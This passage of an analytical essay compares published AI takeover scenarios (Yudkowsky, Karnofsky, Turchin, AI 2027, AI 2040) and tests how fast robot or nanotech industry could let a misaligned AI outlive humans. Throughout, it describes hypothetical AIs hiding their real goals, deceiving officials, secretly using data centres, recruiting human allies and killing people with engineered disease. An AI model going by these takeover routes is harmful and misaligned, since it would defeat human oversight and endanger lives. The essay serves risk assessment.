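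Broadening the scenario from stiff, dry machines to an unspecified improvement on algae makes it more plausible in one way, because an AI that can use any material has a better chance of finding one that works. But it also makes the scenario less plausible in another way, because the detailed calculations of speed and output were for the original machines and don't transfer. The broader description also makes it harder to estimate how long the work would take.

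Removing nanotechnology rules out the sudden, secret attack, but Yudkowsky's wider conclusion could still hold. He also lists an AI that breaks into enough computers to build a smarter successor, and one that treats people as machinery it can manipulate. One commenter thought that if an AI had nothing better than robot factories, people might get two or three chances to get alignment right instead of one.

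Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. A reader who had followed nanotechnology since the 1990s praised it because Yudkowsky had dropped exotic nanotechnology as the main threat. That description largely fits the book's central story, in which an escaped AI gets its early power from human accomplices and an engineered disease. Those steps don't require nanofactories, so a reader who thinks nanofactories are impossible would need a different reason to dismiss them.

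Yudkowsky and Soares still hold the assumption behind the older scenario. The book's companion website argues that a good enough thinker could avoid much of the slow laboratory work, and a quick route to nanotechnology depends on that. The disease also raises the problems that the Boston laboratory trial measured, since somebody has to do the work correctly. If the AI is to keep running after it kills people, it still needs machines to replace them.

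### Scenarios that need no new physics

The takeover scenario in Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay relies on the number of AIs and requires neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology. He supposes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 and takes far more computing power to train than to run. Its developer could then use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on each one.

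To turn these numbers into physical power, the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run computers and build equipment without anyone switching them off. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's data center while appearing to do their jobs. From there they could recruit more people, build factories, develop weapons and take control of other people's military equipment. If companies had already put AIs in charge of many drones, the AIs might find it easy to defend some territory.

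Karnofsky supports the number of AIs with a calculation but offers nothing comparable for the physical steps. He gives no time for building the factories, and he presents the details as speculative examples. The number of copies also doesn't fit with the rented headquarters. Running several hundred million copies would take all the computers that trained the AI, which would be among the largest and most visible computing sites in the world. A rented headquarters with 1% of that capacity could run a few million. That would still be a formidable organisation, but not one comparable with the world's workforce unless the AIs made themselves much more efficient.

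Most of the individual means of takeover in Karnofsky's argument are replaceable. Without robot factories, the AIs could use human allies and existing weapons. They could also deceive their owners or threaten people in power if they had no willing allies. They would still need secure computers, and his claim that a large population of AIs would probably find some is a judgement about people's vigilance as much as about technology. He also argues that AIs could kill, enslave or contain everyone, which is a broader endpoint than extinction. The argument therefore does little to help estimate when AI could become self-sufficient.

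Turchin lists the advantages nanotechnology would give an AI, which are concealment, a sudden attack, independence from human workers, fast construction and much better computers. He then asks whether AI could still kill everyone in a world where neither nanotechnology nor extreme superintelligence is possible. In his scenario, the AI secretly takes over one country, perhaps by advising a puppet leader, builds an economy of robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world with existing kinds of weapons.

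His most useful point is similar to Cotra's later idea of self-sufficiency. An AI needs an industry that runs without humans only if its goal is a world without them, and nanotechnology is just one way to get such an industry.

Turchin's timetable is much weaker. He writes that the robot build-up "may take around 1 year", with chip plants as the main difficulty, but gives no calculation. He also thinks the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy. A country that produces a tenth of the world's output would need 3.3 doublings to reach that size, or one every 3.6 months to do it in a year. Binder's central estimate of the doubling time for a fully automated economy is 11 months, and he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time.

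The build-up also has to stay hidden, because Turchin thinks other countries would attack if they discovered it. He suggests building underground, which rules out solar power, and admits that concealment could be difficult. This seems to understate the problem, since an industry as large as the world economy would need ore, fuel and machinery on a scale that no government could miss. If the build-up takes five years instead of one, the AI has to hide it for five times as long, so a slower build-up would both delay the takeover and make it more likely to fail.

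Turchin also asks why an AI that can take over one country would not take over all of them in the same way. He answers that different governments need different methods, and adds that the pause might let rival AIs take over other countries. The AI would then face competitors that understood what it was doing.

### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give dates for nearly every event. They wrote the scenario after about 25 tabletop exercises and with comments from more than 100 people, and gave it two endings. In the "race" ending, an AI company has a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and superintelligence in December. The AI conceals its real goals, wins officials' trust and gets permission to build robots in special economic zones.

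Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes a passage in which the robot economy has filled those zones, newer ones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors. The scenario therefore allows a little over two years between superintelligence and an enormous robot economy, and about two and a half years between superintelligence and extinction.

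Kokotajlo and his co-authors give two main reasons for thinking robots could multiply this fast. One is that countries converted car factories to weapons production in the Second World War. In the scenario, superintelligent managers convert factories about five times as fast, which the authors call a reasonable guess about which they are very uncertain. At that speed, a conversion that took two years in wartime would take about five months. Epoch AI's fastest figure for turning a car plant into a robot factory is six months, so the guess is bold but not absurd for a single factory.

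The other reason comes from comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it produces. Tesla's Shanghai factory can make 750,000 cars a year, which weigh about 1.5 million tons, while the factory probably weighs well under a million tons. It therefore produces its own weight in less than eight months. But it makes cars rather than more factories, and it uses steel and parts made elsewhere, so the comparison leaves out most of the supply chain. Binder's calculation includes the supply chain and still gives a similar doubling time of about 11 months.

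Epoch AI's production estimate offers a way to check the scenario because it places the surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027, the same month as the scenario's superintelligence. If output starts at 200,000 humanoids a year and grows 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold annually, factories will be making between 2.5 million and 6 million a year by the end of 2029, and will have built roughly 2 million to 3.5 million over those two years. These figures ignore delays in building factories and the shortage of precision gears. A few million humanoids could not fill several industrial zones and part of the ocean, although other types of robot would add to the total. Lee's estimate in Cotra and Lee, 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass deployment, is much further from the scenario's timeline.

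The comparison is somewhat unfair to *AI 2027*, since Epoch AI assumed ordinary managers and mostly ignored robots that build robots. *AI 2027* also points out that a new robot economy can buy what it needs from the human economy and take apart existing equipment, so it can grow faster than it could by supplying itself. If it starts at 1% of the size of world industry in December 2027 and matches it by February 2030, it has to double about every four months. Binder's most optimistic range, for production methods redesigned around cheap robot labour, is four to eight months. The scenario therefore requires roughly the fastest growth that the most favourable published calculation allows, with almost no time for a slow start.

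Companies are already trying smaller conversions. According to The American Spectator's *The Robot Revolution Is Nigh*, Tesla plans to replace production of two car models in California with production of its humanoid robot, and its long-term goal is to make a million robots a year. Such a conversion would be useful evidence of how quickly a car factory can switch to making robots, though a company spending its own money may accept delays that a government-backed superintelligence would not.

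The takeover in *AI 2027* can still happen if the robots come late. The AI already has great influence over government and the media, and people maintain its computers because they trust it. *AI 2027* also says that the AI prefers reliability to speed, because humans still have nuclear weapons and the advantage in physical capabilities, and the AI loses very little by waiting a few more years. A ten-year delay in robots would therefore move the extinction from 2030 to about 2040, unless people regained control during the extra ten years.

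### Revisions to the dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised the forecasts in *AI 2027* several times, but the revisions they have explained are almost entirely about software. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates had been somewhat later. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. They define this milestone as the point when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

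*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved those medians to mid 2028 and mid 2030. The length of coding task that AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, not every 5.5 as the two forecasters had thought. Kokotajlo also came to think that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three, as he had thought before. The update also mentions the rapid growth of revenue from coding tools. None of its reasons concern robots, factories or energy. An August update from the AI Futures Project added more methods for forecasting the automation of coding.

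The forecasts later moved even earlier. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, as in the original scenario, unless people deliberately slowed development. One forecaster's January adjustment for automated hardware research and a more automated economy came closest to a physical revision, but it changed the forecast date of capable AI, not the time robots would need afterwards.

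A reader who wants to update the 2030 extinction date therefore has to estimate how long the robot build-up would take. In April, Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, superintelligence would arrive around May 2029 instead of December 2027. If the robot build-up still took two and a half years after that, extinction would move to late 2031, or to early 2033 if the build-up also ran at 65% speed. Coding speed doesn't determine which date is right, and robot production might even be ahead of the scenario if companies had more time to expand it before superintelligence arrived.

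Critics of *AI 2027* have also mostly concentrated on software. Second Thoughts identifies four conditions for the scenario's short timeline: AI has to speed up its own development enormously, become good at a wide range of work, learn this without much experience outside the laboratory, and get the process started before AI can help much. For this to happen, the essay says, "basically everything will have to go right". None of the four conditions is about building robots, but some of the essay's evidence applies even better to robots than to software. When Waymo rented a parking lot in San Francisco, its idle cars honked at one another during the night, which apparently no one had foreseen. The essay also quotes Google engineer Jeff Dean's rule of thumb that a large computer system usually needs redesigning each time it grows a hundredfold. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 1.6 million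 would be a hundredfold increase.

### A slowdown with fast robots

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario a "wish list". The agreement is a recommendation, but *AI 2040* presents its effects as predictions, so the scenario's physical assumptions can be checked in the same way.

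Those assumptions are surprisingly aggressive for a slowdown scenario. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, AI stays at the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, yet by 2035 it has replaced about 85% of labour and the economy is roughly doubling every year. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

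Growth of 100% a year means a doubling time of one year. Binder estimates 14 months when he includes costlier resources and construction delays, and 26 months when people also consume part of the output. People in *AI 2040* consume a lot. By 2035, the American government pays each citizen about $1 million a year, which totals more than ten times the country's current annual output. The growth rate is possible with Binder's redesigned production methods, but it is well above his central estimate for an economy with consumers.

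The slowdown also shortens the physical delay. By 2040 robots have been doing most of the work for years, so much of what a misaligned superintelligence needed would already be built. The plan depends on researchers using the extra decade to make AI trustworthy. If growth were half as fast, the world would have fewer robots in 2040, and a superintelligence would still depend on human workers in more places.

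### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Means | Time allowed | Support given | Result without the new machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Molecular manufacturing and an unwitting helper | None stated; weeks in Turchin's account | Theoretical designs, AlphaFold | No sudden, secret extinction; other ways to take control remain |
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | Huge numbers of AIs, human allies, existing weapons, factories | None stated | A calculation of the number of AIs; examples of physical steps | Control still possible if the AIs have secure computers |
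| Turchin | A captured government, robots, existing kinds of weapon | About one year for the robots | None for that year | Mass death or control still possible, but AI cannot outlive people |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Trusted access, robots, weapons | Just over two years for the robots | Wartime factory conversion, output of car plants | Control still lost; extinction comes later |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Human helpers, a disease, later machines | No engineering timetable | A story, and arguments about what clever AI could do | Early steps remain; AI still depends on people |
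| *AI 2040* | Robots that people build deliberately | About five years to do most work | Economic modelling | Superintelligence needs more human workers in 2040 |

### Do many routes make up for a weak one?

Critics of these scenarios argue that a vivid mechanism can hide an unsupported step. Readers remember the nanofactory or the ocean full of robots and may not notice that the story skips over years of engineering. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the gap falls between the first crude nanofactory and the machines that spread around the world. In Turchin's, it is the year in which one country secretly matches the world economy. Added details make a scenario easier to picture, but each one must also be true for the scenario to happen as described.

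The usual reply is that a scenario is only one example. Karnofsky asks readers to treat his details that way, and *AI 2027* describes itself as "one of many possible futures". Similarly, someone playing a chess champion can be confident of losing without knowing which moves the champion will make, and refuting one sequence of moves would not improve their chances much.

Doubts about whether diamond machines would work don't justify rejecting all risk from AI, but a misleading example is still a problem. In an online debate over an essay that predicted catastrophe from superhuman AI, one critic complained that the essay described a sudden jump to superintelligence, while its defenders thought the conclusion also held for gradual progress. The critic compared this to warning of an invasion on America's East Coast when the West Coast is just as likely. Either invasion might call for a bigger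 army, but other people could not properly judge a warning that mentioned only the East Coast. The critic also thought the choice of example mattered because three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely.

The reply also works only if the routes can fail separately. If an AI has three independent routes to an endpoint, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66%. Suppose instead that all three depend on the same premise, which has a 40% chance of being true, and that when it is true, each route independently has a 75% chance of working. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 39%. Adding more routes that depend on this premise cannot raise that chance above 40%.

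Yudkowsky's diamond machines, tougher bacteria and improved algae all require an AI that can invent complicated molecular machinery with few experiments, so they are not independent routes. Evidence that the AI would need years of laboratory work would be a reason to expect all three later. Turchin's robot economy and the one in *AI 2027* also rely largely on the same assumptions, since both need reliable robots and a rapid expansion of chip and parts production. If Lee is right about how long that takes, both timetables are far too short.

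The routes to lasting control vary more. Karnofsky's AIs may have to hide their computers, while the AI in *AI 2027* lets people guard and maintain its computers. *AI 2027* describes an escape from the data center as possible but unlikely, because the risk of being noticed would outweigh the benefit to the AI. Better searches for hidden computers would hinder the first plan but do little about the second. Both plans require an AI that can deceive people for a long time, so good methods for identifying an AI's real goals would weaken both.

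Scenarios in which an AI intends to survive human extinction vary much less in their physical assumptions. All of them eventually require either robots that can run industry or self-copying machinery that makes such robots unnecessary. A forecaster who expects neither before 2060 has a strong reason to reject extinction by such an AI in 2030, however many scenarios end that way, but no comparable reason to reject a takeover in 2030.
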